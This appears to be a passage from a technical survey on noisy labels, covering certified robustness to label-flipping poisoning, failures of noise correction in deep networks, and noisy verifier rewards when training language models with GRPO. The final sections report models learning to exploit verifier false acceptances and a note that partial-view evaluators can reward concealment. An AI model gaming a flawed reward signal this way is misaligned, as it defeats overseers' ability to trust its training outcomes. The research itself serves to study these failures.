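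*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) made the exact calculation fast enough for CIFAR-10. If $C$ is small enough, every weight $\alpha_i$ equals $C$ whatever the labels are. The prediction is then a vote in which each training label counts in proportion to its similarity to the test example, and an adversary does best by first flipping the labels that contribute most to the winning side. For example, six labels might contribute 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and −0.3 to the winning side, for a total of 1.2. Flipping the first lowers the total to 0.2, and flipping the second as well lowers it to −0.6, so the prediction withstands exactly one flip.

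With this method, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed above a trivial level up to 1,000 flips, or 2% of the labels. Levine and Feizi's results stop at 500 flips, the maximum possible with 1,000 models. But the certified network is in effect a linear classifier on pretrained features, because it has a single hidden layer of infinite width and no nonlinear step. For networks of finite width $w$, the certificate is only approximate, because the output differs from that of the infinite-width network by an amount of order $\ln w/\sqrt w$.

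The exact method can also improve partition aggregation, which assumes that a single flip is enough to change any model's vote. Suppose ten models vote 8 to 2 and ties favour the winner, so an adversary has to change four votes. Partition aggregation would normally certify the prediction against three flips. If changing each model's vote actually takes 40 flips, the adversary needs 160, and the prediction can be certified against 159.

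Mohgaonkar and colleagues found that for strongly regularised models, which depend little on any individual label, this calculation certified a median of 219 flips on CIFAR-10 with 10 models but only 173 with 1,000. With weak regularisation, more models gave larger certificates. Splitting the data among more models therefore helps when each model is sensitive to individual labels, but it can reduce the certificate when each is already robust. The median of 219 is still lower than Levine and Feizi's 392, even though it excludes misclassified images and theirs counts them as failures.

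### How much damage do chosen flips do?

A successful attack gives an upper bound on the number of flips a prediction can withstand, and a certificate gives a lower bound. Rosenfeld and colleagues measured both on 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish. For more than 99% of test images, they could change an undefended network's prediction with at most 23 flips, or 1.3% of the labels, chosen separately for each image. The smoothed classifier had a certified accuracy of 81.3% against the same number of flips.

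Models trained on small datasets can be even more fragile. Sabanayagam and colleagues cite an experiment on a reduced version of Cora-ML in which flipping one label lowered a network's accuracy by over 17%. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) gives a handwritten-digit example in which changing two training labels changes a prediction.

Overall accuracy may not reveal a targeted attack. In *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), flipping 48 labels (0.5%) made a vehicle classifier mistake 95.7% of trucks for cars, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Trucks made up about 3% of the data, so misclassifying all of them could lower accuracy by at most about 3 points. Accuracy didn't fall at all, perhaps because the classifier recognised few trucks even before the attack, or because random variation between training runs hid the loss.

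Other attacks aim to ruin the whole model. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (2025) reports that flipping a carefully chosen 5% of labels can reduce accuracy or make training unstable. Indiscriminate flips can be much less harmful. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), flipping up to 20% of the labels in two image datasets lowered the accuracy of random forests (which combine many decision trees) by at most 0.75 percentage points, although linear models lost more. Tests with indiscriminate flips provide little evidence that a model would withstand flips aimed at one class or one prediction.

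Certificates for 1% or 2% of labels therefore cover some of the targeted attacks in these experiments. Those percentages are well below the rate of ordinary labelling errors, which is 9% even in the most accurate version of CIFAR-10N.

### The price in clean accuracy

Larger certificates usually mean lower accuracy on clean data. For partition aggregation on CIFAR-10, increasing the number of models from 50 to 1,000 lowers accuracy by about two percentage points if the models share pretrained features. With smoothing, accuracy at telling 1 from 7 was 94.5%, compared with 99.1% for an undefended network. The fast exact method requires strong regularisation, which can also lower accuracy, though Mohgaonkar and colleagues found that accuracy remained competitive.

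Partition aggregation also takes more computing time, because it runs every model for each prediction. Ghitu and Wicker describe this as an unsolved problem for language models. Adding exact calculations for each model took between 5 seconds and almost 2 minutes per CIFAR-10 image, depending on the number of models.

The loss can be larger for rare classes, such as the 239 dermatofibromas in the skin lesion dataset from an earlier section. If someone divided that dataset among 1,000 models, at least 761 of them would have no dermatofibromas in their training data and so could not learn to predict that class. The ensemble would probably misclassify most dermatofibromas, and some of those wrong answers could have large certificates.

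## Why does correction often fail in deep networks?

Correction often fails because a deep network can lower the corrected loss by memorising its training labels, including the wrong ones. The guarantees for forward and backward correction assume unlimited data. On datasets of ordinary size, methods without such guarantees are often more accurate. *Co-teaching* (2018), which introduced one of these methods, leaves guarantees to future work.

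Many researchers blame bad estimates of the transition matrix $T$. *Tackling Noisy Labels with Network Parameter Additive Decomposition* (2024), for example, calls the quality of the estimate decisive. Feng, Zhi and colleagues tested this explanation in *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction* (2026) by training with the exact matrix.

In one experiment, researchers corrupted the labels of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, so they knew $T$. They then trained an 18-layer network with forward correction for 800 passes through the data (epochs) instead of their usual 120, without the additional techniques often used with such methods. Test accuracy first rose above that of uncorrected training, by more on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, but then fell until the correction gave no benefit by the end of training.

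### Why the corrected loss rewards memorisation

For an example with recorded label $\tilde y$, the forward-corrected loss is

$$-\ln \sum_k T_{k\tilde y}\,q_k$$

The sum is an average of the entries in column $\tilde y$ of $T$, weighted by the network's probabilities $q_k$, so it is highest when all the weight is on the largest entry. If the network can fit each example separately, and each has one label, the loss is therefore lowest when the network is certain of the class with the largest $T_{k\tilde y}$, which is the class most likely to produce the recorded label. Under symmetric noise, the largest entry in each column is on the diagonal, so this class is the recorded label itself, and the solution is the same as in uncorrected training.

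Suppose 1,000 scans are all certainly malignant, and the medical channel records 700 of them as positive and 300 as negative. A network that assigns every scan a probability of 1 of being malignant has an average corrected loss of 0.7 × 0.36 + 0.3 × 1.20 = 0.61. A network that has memorised each scan's recorded label has an average corrected loss of 0.7 × 0.36 + 0.3 × 0.11 = 0.28. Memorising the labels wouldn't be possible with unlimited data, because many scans would have the same features but different labels.

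When error rates are unequal, the best-fitting class may differ from the recorded one. Feng and colleagues construct an extreme case:

| True class | Recorded as bird | Recorded as dog | Recorded as cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Dog | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.34 |

The largest entries in the three columns belong to bird, bird and dog. A network that minimises the corrected loss on each image would therefore predict "bird" for images recorded as birds or dogs, "dog" for images recorded as cats, and never "cat". If the classes are equally common and every image clearly belongs to one class, this network classifies about 43% of the training images correctly, compared with 41% for a network that repeats the recorded labels.

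The early rise in accuracy comes from the gradient. Without correction, the slope of the loss with respect to the network's raw score for class $k$ is $q_k - \mathbf 1[k=\tilde y]$. With correction it is

$$q_k - r_k, \qquad r_k = \frac{T_{k\tilde y}\,q_k}{\sum_j T_{j\tilde y}\,q_j}$$

Here $r_k$ is the probability that Bayes' rule gives to class $k$, based on the recorded label and the network's current prediction. Suppose the network gives a scan a 90% chance of being malignant, but the recorded label is negative. Without correction, this label pulls the score for "malignant" down with a strength of 0.9. With correction, $r_k$ is 0.27/0.36 = 0.75, which reduces the strength to 0.9 − 0.75 = 0.15. Wrong labels therefore do less harm while the network is learning patterns that many scans share.

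But the gradient still moves the network's prediction towards the recorded label. Once the network can change its prediction for this scan without changing its predictions for similar ones, nothing counteracts that gradient. The gradient also shrinks whenever the network gives any class a probability near 1, so the network can get stuck predicting the recorded label even when another class would have a lower loss.

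Feng and colleagues simplify the final state by assuming that the training data covers every possible input, with one random label for each. If every image is clear-cut, a network that has memorised symmetric noise is then right exactly as often as the labels are. This is a drastic simplification, but it fits the results of Li, Socher and Hoi (2020), in *DivideMix*, surprisingly well. They replaced a share of the CIFAR-10 labels with random ones, a tenth of which happen to be right, and trained for 300 epochs. The table shows percentages, with test accuracy averaged over the last ten epochs:

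| Labels replaced | Labels still correct | Accuracy, no correction | Accuracy, forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 82 | 82.7 | 83.1 |
| 50 | 55 | 57.9 | 59.4 |
| 80 | 28 | 26.1 | 26.2 |
| 90 | 19 | 16.8 | 18.8 |

A network that has fully memorised its labels also assigns a probability of 1 to every answer it gives, so its confidence exceeds its accuracy by its own error rate.

### Losses with a symmetry property

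Some losses tolerate uniform flips without any correction. Suppose that a loss, added up over all $K$ possible labels, always gives the same total $C$, whatever the network predicts. If errors are spread evenly over the wrong classes, the average loss on an example of true class $y$ is

$$(1-\eta)\,\ell(q,y)+\frac{\eta}{K-1}\bigl(C-\ell(q,y)\bigr)=\left(1-\frac{\eta K}{K-1}\right)\ell(q,y)+\frac{\eta C}{K-1}$$

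If a loss adds up to a constant over all $K$ possible labels, its expected value under uniform label noise at rate $\eta$ is the clean loss times a constant, plus another constant. The noise therefore doesn't change the ranking of networks as long as $\eta$ is below $(K-1)/K$, and training doesn't require knowing $\eta$. The mean absolute error, $1-q_{\tilde y}$, has this property because it adds up to $K-1$, but cross-entropy doesn't.

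This guarantee also assumes unlimited data. With finite data, a network can still reach a mean absolute error of zero by memorising every label. The loss resists memorisation in practice because its gradient is $q_{\tilde y}$ times that of cross-entropy. If the network gives the recorded label a probability of 1%, the gradient with respect to that label's logit has a size of about 0.01 instead of 0.99. This also slows learning from hard examples that are correctly labelled. With 100 classes, every label starts at a probability of about 1%, so learning is slow from the beginning.

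Toner and Storkey (2023) found both effects in *Label Noise: Correcting the Forward-Correction*. On CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise, training with mean absolute error gave 78.9% accuracy, compared with 59.9% for cross-entropy. On EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters with more classes, it gave only 49.8% at 20% noise, compared with 79.9% for cross-entropy.

Generalised cross-entropy, $(1-q_{\tilde y}^a)/a$, approaches cross-entropy as $a$ approaches 0 and equals the mean absolute error at $a = 1$. Toner and Storkey prove that for values in between, it is equivalent to a forward correction that uses a curve instead of a matrix. At $a = 0.5$, the curve maps a clean posterior of (0.8, 0.2) to a noisy posterior of (0.67, 0.33) but leaves (1, 0) unchanged. This amounts to assuming that annotators make more mistakes on doubtful examples.

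### Stopping early

Networks usually learn patterns shared by many examples before they memorise individual wrong labels, so one remedy is to stop training when test accuracy is near its peak. In Li, Socher and Hoi's experiment with half the labels replaced, test accuracy without correction peaked at 79.4%, then fell to 57.9%. They found the peak by checking the test labels after every epoch, which a real user can't do.

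Held-out noisy labels can serve instead, because the network hasn't trained on them and uniform flips don't change the ranking of classifiers. If the error rates are unequal but known, one can apply the corrected loss to the held-out labels. Patrini and colleagues monitored their networks this way.

However, early predictions aren't always reliable. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a network may learn the errors first under heavy noise, or when wrong labels follow an easy pattern and correct ones a hard pattern. A program that relabels examples with these predictions then trains on its own mistakes. Their method waits until the training loss has levelled off, then blends the network's predictions with the recorded labels. This assumes that training with an estimated $T$ has prevented memorisation up to that point, but Feng and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt that.

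### Selecting examples with low loss

Co-teaching trains two networks at once. In each small batch, each network picks the examples on which it has the lowest loss, and the other network trains on them. They start from different random weights and make different mistakes, so each can filter out some errors that the other would have reinforced. The method assumes that wrong labels have higher losses than correct ones. That is often true early in training, but it can fail, as with the rare tumours in an earlier section.

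DivideMix also uses two networks, but it keeps the examples that look mislabelled and discards only their labels:

1. Train both networks on all the data for a short time (10 epochs on CIFAR-10).
2. Fit two bell curves to each network's losses on the training examples. The probability that an example belongs to the lower curve serves as the estimate $w$ that its label is correct.
3. Give these estimates to the other network. If $w$ is at least 0.5, replace the label $y$ by the blend $wy + (1-w)p$, where $p$ is the network's own prediction. Otherwise, discard the label and use the average prediction of both networks.
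4. Train on weighted averages of pairs of images and of their labels, then return to step 2.

When most mislabelled examples in a class have the label of one similar class, the networks fit those wrong labels as early as step 1, and nearly all the losses end up close to zero. For this kind of noise, the program therefore penalises confident predictions during step 1.

### The comparison on standard benchmarks

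Feng and colleagues compare these methods on CIFAR-10 with symmetric noise and on Clothing1M, the clothing photographs with naturally noisy labels. "Mixing" means averaging pairs of examples, as in step 4 above, without any selection or correction. Co-teaching+ is a later version of Co-teaching. The table shows accuracy in percent:

| Method | CIFAR-10, 50% noise | CIFAR-10, 90% noise | Clothing1M |
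|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 79.4 | 42.7 | 69.0 |
| Forward correction | 79.8 | 42.9 | 69.8 |
| Co-teaching+ | 85.7 | 47.9 | – |
| Mixing | 87.1 | 52.2 | 71.3 |
| DivideMix | 94.6 | 76.0 | 74.8 |

The CIFAR-10 figures match the best-epoch results in Li, Socher and Hoi's tests, so they don't show most of the accuracy lost when networks later memorise wrong labels. At 50% noise, forward correction had 59.4% accuracy at the end of training, while DivideMix had 94.4%.

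DivideMix doesn't only select examples. It also uses semi-supervised training (learning from examples without labels), relabelling, mixing and a second network. Forward correction was tested without these additions, so the results don't show that selecting examples is better than correcting for errors. Mixing alone accounts for about half of DivideMix's lead over forward correction at 50% noise. A stripped-down DivideMix, with a single network and an off-the-shelf semi-supervised method, still reached 92.8%.

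On Clothing1M, DivideMix gave the loss on unlabelled images a weight of zero, so semi-supervised training probably explains little of the gap there. It also drew its training batches evenly from the recorded classes, which may have helped.

Symmetric noise on clear photographs is also an unfavourable test for correction. Such noise doesn't change the best classifier, so the only remaining problem is that the network can memorise the wrong labels.

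### What makes correction work again

A simple remedy is to limit what the network can memorise. Feng and colleagues kept the features of a pretrained network fixed and trained only a linear classifier on top, using the exact $T$. Forward correction was then clearly more accurate than uncorrected training at high noise rates. It improved the predicted probabilities more steadily than the accuracy, including at lower noise rates.

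They then added mixing, which makes memorisation harder because the network rarely trains on the same image and label twice. With fixed features, this combination reached 87.3% on CIFAR-10 at 50% noise and 82.5% at 90%, where it beat DivideMix by 6.5 points. On Clothing1M it reached only 61.9%, worse than no correction, perhaps because the fixed features didn't suit the task. Training the whole network from the pretrained starting point gave 88.8% on CIFAR-10 at 50% noise, 68.5% at 90%, and 72.2% on Clothing1M.

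At 50% noise, even the better version is almost 6 points behind DivideMix and only 1.7 points ahead of mixing alone, so Feng and colleagues are too generous in describing these results as fully competitive with selection methods. Their table has no result for pretraining and mixing without correction, so it doesn't show how much the correction contributed.

Toner and Storkey instead put a floor under the training loss. With two clear-cut classes and 40% flips, a network that knows the true classes but not the recorded labels has an average corrected loss of about 0.673 on a large dataset. Memorisation can lower this to 0.511. Whenever the average loss of a batch drops below the floor $B$, their program reverses the direction of training by minimising

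$$\left|\,\text{average loss} - B\,\right|$$

On CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise, the floor raised accuracy from 75.1% to 82.2% with forward correction and from 59.9% to 76.0% without it. The floor alone therefore did about as well as forward correction alone. Computing $B$ requires only the average noise rate, but the formula assumes that every true class is certain and that errors are spread evenly. If errors are uneven, the floor is too high and training may stop before the network has learned enough. On a version of CIFAR-100 with errors between similar classes, the floor lowered the accuracy of training with cross-entropy.

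Another option is to use $T$ to choose training examples. Bae, Shin and colleagues (2024), in *Dirichlet-based Per-Sample Weighting by Transition Matrix for Noisy Label Learning*, repeatedly draw a new training set from the noisy one. An example's chance of selection is proportional to

$$\frac{q_{\tilde y}}{(T^{\top}q)_{\tilde y}}$$

If the network gives a scan a 90% chance of being malignant, this ratio is 1.41 when the recorded label is positive and 0.28 when it is negative, so a label that contradicts the network's prediction is about a fifth as likely to enter the training set as one that agrees with it. On CIFAR-10 with 50% symmetric noise and the exact $T$, resampling reached 66.8% and forward correction 57.4%. The gap was smaller on the worst set of human labels in CIFAR-10N with an estimated $T$, where resampling reached 68.0% and forward correction 64.5%. But the ratio depends on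 the network's own predictions, so it no longer marks a wrong label as suspicious once the network has memorised it.

More labels per example make memorisation less harmful. With ten labels for each scan, the corrected loss is lowest when the implied chance of a positive label, $0.1 + 0.6q$, is as close as possible to the share of positive labels. If a scan is certainly positive and seven of its ten labels are positive, this correctly gives $q = 1$. For such a scan, the fitted answer is wrong only if three or fewer labels are positive, which happens 1.1% of the time, and tied if exactly four are, which happens 3.7% of the time. With one label, it is wrong 30% of the time.

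Feng and colleagues tested forward correction on CIFAR-10 with one to ten labels per image, comparing it with a selection method that identified the correct labels perfectly. As the number of labels increased, the accuracy of forward correction rose steadily towards that of the perfect method, and its probabilities were considerably more reliable. But ten labels cost ten times as much as one, and errors that annotators share would reduce the benefit.

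Feng and colleagues also prove that a noisy label never carries more information about the true class probabilities than a clean one. This helps explain why extra labels are useful, but it can't explain why forward correction performs worse than DivideMix, which uses the same noisy labels.

### How much does a better matrix help?

Feng and colleagues conclude that estimating $T$ is not the fundamental problem. Bae and colleagues' results support this for symmetric noise. On CIFAR-10 with 50% noise, forward correction scored 57.4% with the exact matrix but 71.8% with an estimate from a method called Dual T. The estimate may have done better because it overstated the noise, which would reduce each recorded label's influence on training, but the experiment doesn't establish this. Other estimates gave between 46% and 59%, so the choice of matrix still made a large difference.

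When the errors favour particular classes, an accurate error-rate matrix $T$ can be essential. In Patrini and colleagues' CIFAR-100 test with 60% of labels moved to another class, correction with the exact $T$ recovered nearly all the lost accuracy, but forward correction with an estimated $T$ scored only 15.9%, slightly below uncorrected training. Most labels in every class were wrong in the same way, so an uncorrected network would have learned the wrong answers even from unlimited data. The network trained for 150 epochs and might have memorised more in 800.

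Other results also suggest that better estimates of $T$ help. In the comparison by Zhang, Niu and Sugiyama in an earlier section, the more accurate estimates produced the more accurate classifiers on CIFAR-10. In Feng and colleagues' own table, forward correction reaches 69.8% on Clothing1M, and two methods with improved estimates of $T$ reach 71.0% and 71.5%. De Juan and colleagues' main experiments with their recent estimator don't show whether better estimates improve classification, because they measured the error in $T$ and not the accuracy of a classifier trained with it.

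The experiment with the exact matrix therefore shows that a perfect $T$ isn't enough, but it doesn't show that a poor one is harmless. Held-out noisy labels can help distinguish memorisation from a poor matrix. If the corrected loss keeps falling on the training data but rises on the held-out labels, the network is memorising, and a better matrix alone is unlikely to stop it. If the held-out loss doesn't rise but the network does badly on a small set of trusted labels, the matrix is more likely to be the cause.

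## Does correction work when the noisy labels are rewards for language models?

Correction has improved training when the errors in the rewards are random, but it usually does little more than change the size of the training steps. It hasn't helped when the same mistake happens every time, for example because the answer key is wrong.

A verifier is a program or model that marks a language model's answers right or wrong during training. For a mathematics question it compares the final answer with a reference answer, and for a programming task it runs the code on a set of tests. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the language model writes several answers to each question, and each answer gets a reward $r_i$ of 1 if the verifier accepts it and 0 if not. The most common training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), then computes an advantage for each answer:

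$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{group mean}}{\text{group standard deviation}}$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division.

Verifiers reject some right answers and accept some wrong ones. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a rule-based checker that rejects 12/36 because the reference answer is 1/3. Language models that act as judges may accept wrong answers for superficial reasons. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of such errors and lists the rates that Cai and colleagues measured on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. A language model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. A rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers but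 rejected 10.4% of right ones.

### The factor J

A verifier with constant error rates is a two-class noise channel. The true class of an answer is right or wrong, and the recorded class is accepted or rejected. As before, let $\rho_+$ be the share of right answers recorded as wrong (false rejections) and $\rho_-$ the share of wrong answers recorded as right (false acceptances). A right answer then earns an average reward of $1-\rho_+$ and a wrong one $\rho_-$. The difference is

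$$J = 1-\rho_+-\rho_-$$

The determinant of the transition matrix $T$ is $J$, the average reward for right answers minus the average reward for wrong ones. With the language model judge, these averages are 0.838 and 0.336, so $J$ is 0.502. A perfect verifier would give a $J$ of 1, so the judge makes both this difference and the average training signal in Dr. GRPO about half as large.

Unlike in classification, unequal error rates don't require a different cutoff here, because each answer is either right or wrong. As long as $J$ is positive, right answers get a higher average reward than wrong ones, even if one kind of error is more common than the other.

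Backward correction replaces the rewards with values that have the right averages:

$$\hat r = \frac{r-\rho_-}{J}$$

With the judge's error rates, the corrected reward is 0.664/0.502 = 1.32 for an accepted answer and −0.336/0.502 = −0.67 for a rejected one. Right answers then average 0.838 × 1.32 − 0.162 × 0.67 = 1, and wrong ones average 0.

### Why the correction mostly cancels

GRPO uses only the differences between rewards in a group. Subtracting $\rho_-$ from every reward also lowers the group mean by $\rho_-$, so that part of the correction disappears. Dividing by $J$ multiplies every difference by the same number. Suppose the judge accepts three of eight answers:

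| | Raw rewards | Corrected rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted answer | 1 | 1.32 |
| Rejected answer | 0 | −0.67 |
| Group mean | 0.375 | 0.08 |
| Accepted answer minus mean | 0.625 | 1.245 |
| Rejected answer minus mean | −0.375 | −0.747 |
| Accepted, divided by standard deviation | 1.29 | 1.29 |
| Rejected, divided by standard deviation | −0.77 | −0.77 |

In Dr. GRPO, the correction multiplies the reward part of the update by 1.99 without changing its direction. It has no effect in GRPO, because GRPO divides by the rewards' standard deviation, which grows by the same factor.

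Error rates that vary between questions make little difference. If the rates are the same for all answers to a given question, correction gives more weight to questions with noisier marks, but the same answers gain and lose probability. Only errors that depend on the answer itself can change which answers gain probability, and constant rates can't describe those errors.

El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, recognise that the division cancels the correction, so their method also replaces the standard deviation with an estimate of its value under clean rewards. This changes the relative weights of questions. With clean rewards, the small standard deviation on a hard question gives it extra weight, but noise keeps the standard deviation large. At the judge's error rates, noise cuts the signal to 51% on a question the model gets right half the time, and to 23%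 on one it gets right 5% of the time. Dividing the corrected rewards by the clean standard deviation would restore the full signal on both.

But that value is hard to estimate from a handful of answers. At the error rates of one reward model in the experiments, a group with four of five answers accepted gives an estimated variance of −0.32. Variances can't be negative, so the program substitutes a small positive constant.

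Cai and colleagues also have a forward correction, which needs only the rate of false rejections, $\rho_+$. Weights of $\rho_+$ for accepted answers and $\rho_+-1$ for rejected ones would work. For the judge these are 0.162 and −0.838, so right answers average 0 and wrong ones −0.502. But these weights equal the raw rewards minus 0.838, so subtracting the group mean would cancel that constant and give back the uncorrected update.

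Gupta and Joshi report that Cai and colleagues avoid the cancellation by applying both corrections after the comparison with the group. Even then, adding a constant to every answer's advantage doesn't change the average update, because the probabilities of all possible answers sum to 1. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) therefore describe the correction as effectively a change in the learning rate.

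### What the corrections achieved

A larger step can still be useful when training time is limited. Gupta and Joshi report that when Cai and colleagues simulated false rejections that depended on the answer's format, forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real verifiers, the gains over a rule-based reward were 1.2 to 2.8 points. Cai and colleagues estimate the rate of false rejections during training by having a small language model recheck about 10% of the answers that the rules reject.

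El Mansouri and colleagues trained two small models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Reward models, which score answers without seeing a reference, served as verifiers. To estimate the error rates, the researchers set aside 20% of the questions and altered numbers in half of the correct answers to create wrong ones. They then trained with Dr. GRPO. The table shows accuracy in percent:

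| Model in training | Reward model | J | No correction | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 0.46 | 72.6 | 74.9 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | AceMath-7B-RM | 0.59 | 70.9 | 73.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 0.46 | 64.0 | 68.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AceMath-7B-RM | 0.59 | 52.5 | 59.2 |

The largest gain was 6.7 points. On programming tasks, where the reward model accepted 53% of wrong answers, the gains were 1.5 and 0.1 points. Correction also helped in all 16 of the main Dr. GRPO comparisons with simulated flips, by up to 15.5 points.

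The consistency of the gains suggests a real effect, but it may not come from removing noise. The experiments used the AdamW optimiser, which largely adjusts for the overall size of the updates. Multiplying the reward by a constant therefore mainly changes its balance with a penalty for drifting from the original model. At AceMath's error rates, correction is roughly equivalent to cutting this penalty by 41%. An uncorrected run with a smaller penalty would show how much of the gain this explains, but the experiments don't include one. In three simulated settings, the corrected Llama model outperformed the one trained on clean rewards by 3 to 5 points, which removing noise alone wouldn't explain.

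One version of the GRPO experiments accidentally shows how much accuracy varies by chance. The researchers corrected the rewards and then divided by the standard deviation of the corrected rewards. Because of the cancellation, this should be the same as no correction, but accuracy differed by −3.7, +0.8 and −0.3 points in the three comparisons. By the researchers' own argument, the 3.7-point loss is more likely to be chance, though they take it as evidence that correcting the mean isn't enough. Their full GRPO method gained between 2.2 and 2.8 points, less than the largest of these differences.

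The main experiments also left out a standard safeguard that limits how far one update can change an answer's probability. In a short test with 10% false acceptances and 20% false rejections, adding a common version of this limit raised the score without correction from 51.3% to 57.0%. Correction alone gave 58.0%, and the two together gave 61.0%.

The estimated error rates may also be inaccurate. A reward model may easily reject an answer with an altered number but still accept the mistakes that the language model makes on its own. AceMath's rate of false acceptances during training could therefore be higher than the estimated 2%.

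### Above, at and below zero

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived what random errors do to GRPO over time. In the simplest case, the model has a chance $p$ of answering a question wrongly, and this changes at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where $\eta$ is here the learning rate and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the noisy rewards. If $J$ is positive, wrong answers die out. If it is zero, nothing changes on average, and if it is negative, wrong answers take over. According to this theory, every positive $J$ leads to the same final accuracy, and noise only delays it.

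To test this, the researchers trained a model with 3 billion parameters on 10,239 Python problems and flipped the verifier's marks at random. It solved about 12.8% of the validation problems before training. The table shows averages over five runs:

| J | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
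| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The results change direction around $J = 0$, as predicted. False acceptances also did more harm than false rejections at the same $J$, and the formula explains why, at least early in training. When 87% of answers are wrong, accepting 70% of them makes the rewards vary a lot, and dividing by their large standard deviation $\sigma$ shrinks the signal. At the starting accuracy, $J/\sigma$ is 3.0 with clean rewards, 1.6 with only false rejections and 0.7 with only false acceptances.

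The claim that noise affects only the speed is less secure. The noisy runs still hadn't caught up when training ended at 1,410 steps. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested whether more computation closes the gap by having two small models write more answers per question on GSM8K, but the gap persisted. The theory also predicts that a smaller $J$ leads to a lower final accuracy if training includes a penalty for drifting from the original model, because the reward then has to balance the penalty.

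### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Random errors have no pattern for the model to learn. But if a verifier wrongly accepts every answer with a certain feature, training can make that feature more common, which raises the error rate. Egashira and colleagues studied this with sums of decimal numbers, where a program can always compute the true answer. They built various errors into the verifier and trained two models for 500 steps.

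False rejections mostly delayed learning, even when they were systematic. When the verifier rejected every answer written in English, one model switched to Chinese and then learned the task. The exception is a verifier that rejects every answer in a subject area, because the model then cannot earn a reward there.

False acceptances did more damage. When the verifier accepted answers that were only approximately right, nearly every answer earned a reward by about step 50. With $\rho_-$ close to 1 and few false rejections, $J$ is close to 0, so learning stopped at a mediocre level. Other false acceptances depended on whether an answer showed a particular habit of wording. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% for one such habit and 0.6% for another, compared with 85.6% for clean training. The first habit tended to appear with sound working, but the second tended to appear with a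 poor way of solving the problem, so rewarding it taught the model to do sums badly.

The value of $J$ before training doesn't predict these outcomes. Accepting approximate answers only if they were too high, or only if they were too low, halved the range of wrong answers that earned a reward. This lowered the starting error rate, but the final accuracy was worse, probably because the model learned to miss consistently in one direction. For the habits of wording, how often the habit appeared at the start and whether answers with it tended to be right were better predictors than $J$.

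A correction that assumes constant error rates cannot account for a rate that training changes. Occasionally using a true verifier helped more. Using it every tenth step mostly repaired the runs that had levelled off, but the collapsing runs needed it every second step. The models usually kept the habit and learned to combine it with correct working.

Persistent errors can be harmless. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a small programming model on 250 tasks, with rewards from either the original tests, about three per task, or a newer set of about 105 per task. The original tests accept some wrong programs every time. They raised the training reward by 8.4 points, but accuracy on new tasks was only 0.2 points lower than with the larger set. False acceptances didn't become more common during the 400 training steps. The model already made the mistakes that the tests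 accepted before training, and those mistakes had no common feature it could learn to reproduce.

Using language models as judges may be riskier. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which 5 of 10 training runs collapsed once the model found a kind of answer that its judge wrongly accepted. A panel of judges offers limited protection because judges share errors. An evaluator who sees only part of a model's behaviour can also reward concealment.

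### When the answer key is wrong

A wrong reference answer is a systematic error tied to one question. The verifier rejects every right answer and accepts one particular wrong answer. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 30% of the time, gives one popular wrong answer 40% of the time, and gives other wrong answers the remaining 30%. If the popular wrong answer is the reference, the verifier rejects all right answers and accepts 57% of the wrong ones, so $J$ is −0.57 on this question.

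If half the questions are like this and the rest have perfect references, the average $J$ is still 0.21. A correction based on the average rates would multiply every update by 4.7, including those that train the model to give the popular wrong answers.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested how much harm wrong reference answers do. They started from a dataset that Shao and colleagues had built from a language model's answers that had been marked wrong. Training on it had seemed to work almost as well as training on correct answers, lowering the MATH-500 score by less than 5 points. But when Zhu and Kang checked 20 of the supposedly wrong answers, 8 were right. Some problems had several valid answers, but the key listed only one. In other cases, the checking program had marked an equivalent form of the correct answer as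 wrong.

They had GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each problem, compared the supposedly wrong answers with these lists, and had GPT-5 judge the answers that still looked wrong. People found no mistakes by this judge in a final sample of 100. This process removed 16.4% of the dataset because the supposedly wrong answers were found to be correct, and left 12,769 problems with wrong references. GPT-5 Pro may have listed some invalid answers, but this would only remove a few more problems.

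Training on the remaining wrong answers left the model 9.0 points less accurate on MATH-500 than clean training did, and 10.0 and 8.5 points less accurate on two sets of competition problems. This was no better than rewarding the model only for putting its answer in a box. When the model had several attempts at each question, it solved fewer questions than before training. Because the wrong answers came from the same model, they were easy for it to find, and it earned about 2.5 times as much reward as in clean training. It became more confident in mistakes it already tended to make.

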